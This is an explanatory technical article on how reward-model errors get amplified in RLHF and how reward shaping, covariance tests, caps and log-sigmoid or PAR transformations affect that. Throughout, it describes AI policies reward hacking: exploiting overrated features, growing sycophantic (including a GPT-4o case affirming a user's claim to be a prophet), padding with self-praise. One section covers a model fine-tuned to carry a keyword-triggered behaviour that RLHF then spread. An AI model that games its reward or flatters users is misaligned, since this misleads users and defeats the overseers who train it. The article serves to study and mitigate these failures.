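# How reward shaping affects reward-model errors in RLHF, and how well the defences work

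## How RLHF trains on a learned reward, and what reward shaping means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and many leading chat models since have used some version of it. Engineers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, and training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Engineers also often alter the score before the training algorithm receives it. This is called reward shaping, and it can make the effect of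 those errors larger or smaller.

### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard three-step recipe to InstructGPT. First, engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them, a step for which InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, for which InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts.

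A comparison consists of two answers to the same prompt and an annotator's choice between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, connects such choices to scores. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A score gap of zero means an even chance that either answer is preferred, a gap of 0.5 means a 62 percent chance for the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), averaged over the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons within one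 prompt don't determine how its answers should score relative to answers to other prompts.

### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model as it was before this stage. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it should track is the true reward.

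In each round of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for this stage, the policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes each token (a word or piece of a word) more or less probable according to its advantage, which is how much better the response turned out after that token than expected before it. The expectation comes from a critic, another network that predicts the reward still to come from the unfinished response. To limit the size of each step, PPO tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

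DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a critic. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets that advantage. Omitting the critic saves memory, and the training signal then depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

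In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. Researchers often use it as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning, because it also selects for whatever the reward model overrates.

A policy that chases the score freely can drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The usual restraint is a charge for differing from the reference policy. Its measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: take the policy's own responses, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. For best-of-N the conventional value is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. With x for the prompt, y for the response and π for the policy, the training objective becomes

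maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To derive this result, we divide the objective by β, write r/β as log exp(r/β), and combine it with the logarithm that contains π_ref. This gives minus the KL divergence between π and π_opt, plus a term that does not depend on π. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

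Because of the exponential, a small, consistent error in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long, of equal quality. The reference policy gives the long one 20 percent of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 0.5, which corresponds to a mild 62-to-38 preference. The optimal policy gives the long answer 40 percent of the time when β is 0.5 and 97 percent of the time when β is 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and Lambert notes that many runs on problems with checkable answers now omit the KL penalty.

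### Three kinds of error

Different kinds of reward-model error respond very differently to optimisation. One kind is random noise, which is unrelated to any feature of the response. For example, an annotator misreads a question, or two annotators disagree about a close call, and the label could as easily have gone the other way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated this noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by drawing labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent differed from what the underlying scores would have given without noise.

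Some noise survives into the reward model's scores, where it wastes effort but need not do worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked through the case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both with normal distributions. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a true gain of

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

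If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so on these assumptions more optimisation always helps at least a little. If true reward falls during training, some other kind of error must be the cause.

Systematic error, or bias, depends on a feature of the response. The standard example is length. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and keep doing so after extra words stop helping. Reward models can also favour agreement with the user. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert cites a conversation in which it affirmed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet, and observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by overweighting supportive answers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang,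 Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that verbosity and flattery are so common because preference training reduces many criteria to one number, which mostly reflects surface traits that are easy to learn.

Tail error is a very large overestimate on a few rare responses. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, mentions policies that repeat rare tokens which trigger an artefact in the reward model. Ordinary testing would almost never turn up such a response, but the closed-form optimum would. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points while all others score the same. With β at 0.1, the exponential multiplies the response's weight by about 485 million, giving it more than 99 percent of the probability. A training run that never samples the response will not reach this optimum, but the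 arithmetic suggests why a KL penalty can fail against tail error.

### What "reward shaping" covers

The term "reward shaping" comes from classical reinforcement learning, where the best-known result on it, from 1999, concerns extra rewards that speed up learning without changing the optimal policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, defines shaping similarly, as a change to the reward that does not substantially alter the optimal policy. But the survey's list of current uses includes rewards for length, format, style and grammar, and an engineer who adds a length penalty usually wants the optimal policy to change. In work on language models, the term now covers at least three practices.

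Score transformations apply a function to the reward model's output. Engineers squeeze scores into the range 0 to 1, "whiten" them to zero mean and unit variance, or cap them. These transformations may keep the ranking of responses while changing the gaps between their scores, and the optimal policy depends on those gaps.

Engineers also add rewards for individual steps or tokens. Standard RLHF scores only the whole response, and that score gives little information about which part of a long solution earned it. The added rewards can come from a process reward model, for instance, which scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer. The classical theorem applies to added step rewards, but only to those of a particular form.

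Correction terms add a penalty or bonus to offset a known bias. For example, the training recipe DAPO penalises responses that exceed a length threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess length. In the two-answer example above, subtracting 0.4 from the long answer's score would cut the error to 0.1.

Lambert also uses "shaped reward" for the score minus the KL penalty. This usage is fairly common, but it is better to treat the KL penalty separately, because it depends on how far the policy has moved, whereas a length penalty depends only on the response.

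Yang and colleagues argue that a sparse reward has fewer degrees of freedom, so every added component gives the policy one more thing to exploit. This is plausible for step rewards and correction terms, which add new signals with their own errors, but less clear for a transformation that adds no new information about the response.

### Amplification, measured against what?

Training amplifies a bias if the policy shows the wrongly rewarded feature more often than a baseline does. Two baselines are in use, the reference policy and the same training without shaping, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. In the two-answer example with β at 0.1, the reference policy gives the long answer 20 percent of the time, the optimal policy without shaping 97 percent, and the optimal policy with the 0.4 correction 40 percent. The corrected run has therefore doubled the bias relative to the reference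 policy, but it has removed most of the increase seen without shaping.

Comparing a shaped run with the reference policy measures the whole effect of RLHF, including shaping. Only a comparison with an unshaped run isolates the effect of shaping, and it needs care, because a shaped run that simply learns more slowly will also show less of the feature. Wang and colleagues use "amplification" even more loosely, to mean the general pressure that optimisation puts on a flawed reward.

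### Gold reward models

All of this requires some way of knowing the true reward, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of every run. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, a method that much of the later research has copied. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, held out a tenth of these for validation, trained smaller proxy reward models on the rest, and optimised a policy against the proxies. They could then score the policy with the gold model at every point in the optimisation. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the proxies are deliberately smaller, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network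 of limited capacity to capture.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. The falling stage is what researchers call overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO

where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b. They chose that formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000, which is a much stronger test than a good fit after the fact. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but overoptimised by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues attribute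 the decline mostly to the proxy meeting responses unlike its training data, with length as their illustration. That is an interpretation of the constant b; they did not measure which features the policy had exploited.

Aouad and colleagues returned to the method in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on the permitted KL divergence, K. In their theoretical model, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The predicted dependence on M fitted their measurements closely, and still held when a third of the labels were wrong. They tested it with best-of-N and by reweighting sampled responses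 according to the closed-form optimum, without training a policy.

Neither study reshaped the reward before optimising against it, so both are evidence about optimisation in general. They also share a weakness of the gold method that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Reward models tend to resemble one another, and the experiments don't measure the gap between labels and what people really want. If the gold model overrates long answers, it will rate a proxy that learns the same bias as accurate and a policy that pads its answers as improved.

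## Predicting which reward-model errors training will amplify

A gold reward model can show that a policy has gone wrong, but not which of the proxy's errors the policy exploited. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a test that predicts, before any training, whether a policy will exploit the proxy's errors on a given feature. They developed it to explain sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but it applies to any detectable feature of a response. The test uses the reference policy as its baseline, so it does not isolate the effect of shaping.

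### The covariance test

Let g be 1 for a response that has the feature and 0 for one that does not. In the closed-form optimum, each response's weight is w = exp(r/β), and Z is the average weight under the reference policy. After training, the feature's rate is therefore E[g·w] / E[w], with both averages taken over the reference policy's responses. Subtracting the original rate, E[g], gives

change in rate = (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

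Because E[w] is always positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the reference policy. This holds for each prompt separately, so the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. The overall change is the average over prompts.

For a yes-or-no feature with reference rate p, the formula becomes

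change in rate = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀) / E[w]

where W₁ is the average weight of responses with the feature and W₀ the average weight of those without it.

Suppose a user states a falsehood. The reference policy agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user the other 70 percent, and the reward model scores agreement 1.5 and correction 1.0. With β at 1, the two weights are 4.48 and 2.72 and their average is 3.25, so agreement rises by 0.21 × 1.76 / 3.25, or about 11 percentage points, to 41 percent. It rises to 54 percent when β is 0.5 and to 98 percent when β is 0.1, although the reward model's error is the same size each time. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

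When β is large compared with the spread of scores, w is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula reduces to a comparison of averages:

change in rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it) / β

Under weak optimisation, a feature becomes more common if responses that have it score higher on average. In the example, this approximation predicts a rise of 10.5 percentage points at β = 1, close to the true 11.4. At β = 0.1 it predicts an impossible rise of 105 percentage points, so it can't be trusted to give the size of the change under strong optimisation.

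Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that a reference policy confident of the facts is nearly immune, because it almost never agrees with the falsehood. That protection is much weaker when β is small. If the policy in the example agreed only once in 1,000 responses, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would still agree 13 percent of the time.

### When rare high scores reverse the prediction

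Under strong optimisation, the mean gap can get the direction of change wrong because a few very high scores can dominate, as with tail error. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which rare, very high-scoring responses without the feature turn a predicted increase into a decrease. It is more worrying when a predicted decrease becomes an increase. Suppose the reward model usually gets the example right, scoring corrections 1.5 and agreement 1.0, but scores one agreeing response in 100 at 3.0. Agreement averages only 1.02, so the mean gap predicts that training will reduce it, but strong optimisation can increase it by favouring the rare responses that score 3.0.

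| β | Agreement if it always scores 1.5 and correction 1.0 | Agreement if it usually scores 1.0, rarely 3.0, and correction 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 98% | over 99% |

In the last column, agreement first falls, then rises until it dominates. Whether the feature's rate rises or falls at each point depends on its covariance with the reward under the current policy, not the reference policy. That covariance changes sign once the rare responses become common enough. Someone who checked the policy at β = 0.5 could reasonably conclude that the reward model was reducing sycophancy.

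The full covariance test, which includes the exponential, predicts the reversal only if the sample contains the rare responses. They make up 0.3 percent of the reference policy's output here, so a sample of 100 responses would include none of them 74 percent of the time.

### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N has its own exact formula, and it depends on ranks instead of scores. Let U be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(N−1), and it could have been any of the N draws. Ignoring ties, this gives

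change in rate = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In best-of-N sampling, the size of a score gap does not matter, only which answer scores higher. In the original example, the system returns an agreeing answer unless all N draws are corrections, so the rate of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N, which is 51 percent for best-of-2, 76 percent for best-of-4 and over 99 percent for best-of-16. A gap of 0.001 would produce the same rates. Rare high scores can still reverse the direction of the effect, but they are unlikely to appear unless N is large. In the second example, best-of-16 cuts agreement to about 5 percent, whereas best-of-1,000 raises it to 95 percent. A best-of-N experiment with small N is therefore an unreliable guide to what strong reinforcement learning will do.

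### How labellers' bias becomes a reward gap

Reward models can learn from preference labels to favour agreement with the user. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between two responses is the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. Shapira and colleagues therefore define labeller bias as the average log-odds that a labeller chooses the agreeing response in mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. If labellers' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, labeller bias equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting responses.

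Counting wins in a preference dataset can wrongly predict which traits training will amplify, because a trait can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. For example, labellers might choose nine in ten agreeing responses 60 percent of the time, but choose the tenth, which is dangerous, only once in 1,000 comparisons. Agreement would then win 54 percent of all comparisons, but its average log-odds would be −0.33, so weak optimisation would make it rarer.

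Real preferences may also not fit any consistent set of scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which labeller bias is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07. They prove that the gap must be positive if the bias is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is fairly demanding. When all the preference probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the average error is 3 percentage points, the guarantee applies only if the bias exceeds 0.33, equivalent to a 58 percent preference.

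Training can greatly amplify even a small bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate the effect of a shift in labellers' preferences from 50 to 53 percent, which creates a reward gap of about 0.12. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by 3.3, enough to raise agreement in the running example from 30 to 59 percent. Buying more labels averages out random noise but does not remove a shift that labellers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distress among annotators causes the shift, but they have not tested this. The arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

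Labellers may prefer agreement with a falsehood because they like a supportive tone or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they do not test this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that people like being agreed with. Participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9 percent higher in quality.

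Results from actual preference datasets are more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the chosen and rejected responses were in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

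The theory assumes an ideal reward model that treats every prompt separately, so under it, rewarding agreement with true claims does no harm. A real reward model generalises across prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that it might learn to reward agreement in general from data in which agreement was mostly correct. They did not test this by training a reward model on the data.

### Does the measured gap predict what happens?

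Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a falsehood. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer or a challenge to the model's own answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with three reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher mean score on about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the small one.

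They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-N on a different language model. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A public checkpoint trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but they did not train that checkpoint, so it is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the best-of-N result.

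Style may explain part of the gap. The researchers instructed the model either to support the user or to prioritise accuracy, and the supportive answers may also have been warmer or more assertive. The researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Also, if a type of response makes up one in 100 agreeing responses, a sample of 64 has a better-than-even chance of containing none, so the measurement is a better guide to weak optimisation than to strong optimisation.

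Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained policies with GRPO, using a language model as the judge and rubrics that emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make the judge reward sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, policies trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the suppressing rubrics. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. It was in the expected direction for all 20 values, whereas the direction varied for 20 randomly chosen values. This supports the prediction about direction, though the effect is modest even for values chosen to produce it.

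In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced an error by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. This bonus is a form of reward shaping. On an instruction-following test, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the same training without the bonus.

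The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. Exploitation began sooner for features that were already more strongly associated with successful responses. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. On one dataset, exploitation began at step 478 for a feature with a ratio of 0.53, at step 301 for 0.86 and at step 116 for 1.09. The other dataset showed the same order. The covariance formula suggests that this happens because the bonus gives every feature some positive covariance with the reward, which increases if the feature is associated with good answers and decreases if it is associated with bad ones. Under the formula, this covariance is also tiny for very rare features, and the researchers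 suspect that rarity explains why the policy didn't exploit the bonus in the other two combinations. Six cases of exploitation are a small sample, but they seem to fit the theory's broad predictions.

### A bias that no annotator wanted

Labellers can pass on a bias they do not have. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to respond in one of two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its responses to such prompts were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI". The rest were poor, often harmful, and did not mention AI.

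They then ran a standard RLHF pipeline on this model. It wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and they trained a reward model on the best and worst of each four. On a general set of test prompts, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under PPO and from 0.20 to 0.60 under best-of-16. The KL coefficient in the PPO runs was only 0.001, so the KL penalty barely constrained the policy.

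When two responses had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. But the policy rarely produced such pairs. It produced good answers with the keyword and bad answers without it, and the comparisons didn't record why an answer was chosen. In 41.21 percent of the training pairs only the chosen response contained the keyword, and in 0.12 percent only the rejected one did. Human annotators' choices showed the same pattern, at 36.05 and 1.31 percent. The reward model therefore learned to reward the keyword itself. On new pairs with similar content, it gave the "AI" version the higher score 76.9 percent of the time.

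Hahm and colleagues next replaced this reward model with four public ones that had not been trained on the data. All four scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar, yet best-of-N with any of them still made the keyword more common. According to the covariance test, training amplifies whatever accompanies high scores in the reference policy's own responses, and here the keyword accompanied the good answers. A feature can therefore become more common without any reward-model error, and an auditor who edits one feature at a time can correctly find a reward model unbiased and still fail to predict the result.

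Further controls support this explanation. Best-of-16 raised the share of responses with the keyword from 11.0 to 33.2 percent when those responses were only slightly better than the others, but did not raise it when they were about equally good. The researchers also trained two ordinary models, without the planted link between keyword and quality, against reward models fitted to the biased data. The keyword rate rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other. The learned error therefore raises the keyword rate by itself, but much less than in the original runs.

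Quality rose along with the bias in the main experiment, so this was not overoptimisation in the usual sense. A feature can spread whether quality rises or falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature, and shows that the outcome depends on how the two vary together across the reference policy's responses. If the spurious feature is strongest in poor responses, a small β can make it dominate, which lowers quality.

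Hahm and colleagues planted an extreme link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces anything like it. Milder links seem likely to be common, because the reference policy learned its style and its skills from the same text. The mechanism does not require intent, although the word "tampering" suggests it.

### What the test needs, and what it cannot see

To run the test, an engineer needs the reward model, a set of prompts, many responses to each prompt from the reference policy, and a detector for the feature. Sampling from the reference policy matters because the covariance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so a result from one policy may not hold for another, or for the same policy after more fine-tuning.

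Some behaviours are much harder to detect than others. A program can count words or search for "AI", but detecting sycophancy requires judging whether the user's claim is true and whether the response endorses it, perhaps only by omission. The language-model grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 responses. If a detector's mistakes are unrelated to the reward, they shrink the measured covariance but don't change its sign, as long as the detector does better than chance. Mistakes concentrated among high-scoring responses can reverse the sign. The detector's accuracy matters even more if the detector is used in training, as in the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derive from their formula.

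The test only covers features that someone thought to measure. If an engineer had received Hahm and colleagues' model from someone else, they might have checked length, flattery and formatting, found nothing alarming, and never counted the word "AI". Automated searches for candidate features help somewhat. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices. It keeps the explanations that hold up when the responses are edited and that come from cases where the reward model disagreed with people. With the four public reward models, the method would probably miss the word "AI", because those models did not favour it when someone added it to a response.

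*UNMASK* (2026) presents a search for surface features that predict which response people prefer. On a benchmark of human preferences, it recovered known biases involving length, formatting and refusals without any hint to look for them. But on one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features held up. The search alone could not show whether that part had no surface bias or had one that the search's vocabulary of features could not express.

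## Rescaling, centring and capping the reward score

The covariance test uses the reward model's scores unchanged, but engineers often rescale, centre, cap or otherwise transform them before training. They often choose these transformations to keep training stable rather than to correct a particular error. The transformations usually preserve the ranking of the responses to a prompt, but some still change the trained policy a great deal.

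### What each transformation does to the optimal policy

In the closed-form optimum, each response has the weight π_ref · exp(r/β). Subtracting a constant c(x) from the score of every response to a prompt multiplies all the weights, and their sum Z(x), by exp(−c(x)/β), so the policy stays the same. Centring alone can steady the training updates, but it can't make a bias better or worse at the optimum.

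Multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, because exp(c·r/β) = exp(r/(β/c)). Whitening subtracts the dataset's mean from every score and divides by the dataset's standard deviation. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 3, whitening them is equivalent to tripling β. It reduces the amplification of errors only as much as that larger KL penalty would, and it also slows the learning of real quality. Two runs with the same nominal β are therefore constrained differently if their scores are scaled differently.

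A curved function f instead changes the odds between responses A and B by a factor of exp((f(r_A) − f(r_B))/β). Near a score r, f acts like multiplication by its slope f′(r), so the effective KL coefficient there is β/f′(r). The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, has a slope of 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.045 at z = 3. The effective coefficient is therefore 4β at z = 0 and about 22β at z = 3, where a further rise in score adds little to the shaped reward.

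The effect of a curve also depends on where zero is, and reward-model scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would move the scores to the flat part of the sigmoid. Engineers therefore centre the scores first, often by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt.

Best-of-N depends only on how the responses rank, so applying a strictly increasing function to their scores doesn't change the result. A hard cap creates ties among responses that score above it, but it never moves an overrated response below the others. Best-of-N experiments with a single reward model, such as those of Shapira and colleagues, therefore provide no evidence about the effects of rescaling the score or applying a nonlinear increasing function to it.

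### What a cap removes and what it leaves

In the earlier example, a user states a falsehood and the reward model slightly overrates agreement. To add a tail error to this moderate bias, suppose the reference policy also produces garbage once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10. Agreement has a reference probability of 0.300 and a score of 1.5, while correction has a reference probability of 0.699 and a score of 1.0.

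| Reward used in training | β | Agree | Correct | Garbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% |
| Raw score | 1 | 5.3% | 7.5% | 87.2% |
| Score capped at 2 | 1 | 41.3% | 58.4% | 0.2% |
| Sigmoid centred on 1.0 | 1 | 32.6% | 67.2% | 0.2% |
| Sigmoid centred on 1.0 | 0.245 | 41.2% | 58.2% | 0.6% |

With the raw score, garbage comes to dominate. A cap at 2 prevents this. The sigmoid at β = 1 shrinks the gap between agreement and correction from 0.5 to 0.12, so agreement rises only from 30.0 to 32.6 percent. That looks better than the cap, but the sigmoid would shrink a real difference in quality just as much. Lowering β to about 0.245 restores the ratio of agreement to correction in the unshaped run. Garbage then stays at 0.6 percent, but agreement returns to 41 percent.

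The cap works on the tail error because a score of 10 lies far outside the range of ordinary answers. An error of 0.5 lies inside that range, and no function of the score alone can distinguish it from half a point of real quality. A cap at 1.0 would remove the bias, but only by treating every answer above 1.0 as equally good.

The measured increase in agreement again depends on the baseline. The cap raises agreement almost eightfold from the unshaped run, from 5.3 to 41.3 percent, because garbage no longer displaces it. The reference policy starts at 30.0 percent, so the increase from that baseline is much smaller and almost exactly what the original example gave without any garbage.

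Bounding the reward also gives only limited protection against garbage, because it delays the takeover without ruling it out. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most exp(1/β), which is about 55 when β is 0.25 and 22,000 when β is 0.1. At β = 0.05, garbage gets 84 percent of the probability even with the sigmoid.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

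Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this has probability σ(r − r_ref). They want the trained policy to give each response the weight

π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

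The closed-form optimum gives it the weight π_ref · exp(reward/β). The two match if the reward is

log σ(r − r_ref)

This function is nearly a straight line with slope 1 well below the reference score, and it flattens towards zero above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, although a person would barely notice the difference between the two responses and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01.

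The reference score determines where the curve starts to flatten. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile of scores for the reference policy's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, they scored variations of "I can't answer that". In a test on helpfulness, centring without the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts, and applying the curve without centring did worse than using the raw score.

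The derivation also shows how to combine several reward models, by transforming each score and then adding the results. If the judgements on each property are independent for a given response, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose response A has a 90 percent chance of beating the references on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while response B's chances are 45 and 99 percent. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because B's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The transformed scores favour A, whose probability of being good in both respects is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about 1.8 times B's 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. Transforming the scores before adding them can therefore change the ranking of responses, so here the transformation does affect best-of-N.

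The experiments used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model against reward models of 220 million parameters. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their biases.

In the same paper, policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Both habits were much less common with the transformed reward at similar KL divergence, a comparison that separates the effect of the curve's shape from that of its scale. The result is evidence that a curve can reduce systematic errors as well as tail errors. It doesn't contradict the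 three-response example, in which the bias lies close to the centre of the curve. The curve is flat for answers well above the reference, so a habit that mostly adds points to those answers raises the transformed reward only slightly, whereas a bias that lifts mediocre answers keeps most of its effect.

### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, omit the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), scores M reference responses to each prompt and uses the reward

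(1/M) · Σ σ(r − r_ref,m)

This is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response to the references, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a very bad response can still produce a large negative reward.

Fu and colleagues based this formula on two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable and so distort the advantages that PPO computes from them. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. A policy starts close to the reference policy, so its centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

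They support the first principle by proving that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and the return is the discounted sum of rewards that the critic learns to predict. With their γ of 0.999, that limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain anything about rewards between 0 and 1, so the case for bounding rewards depends on the experiments.

For the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the prompts in the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning. Win rates are adjusted for response length, and 50 percent means no improvement.

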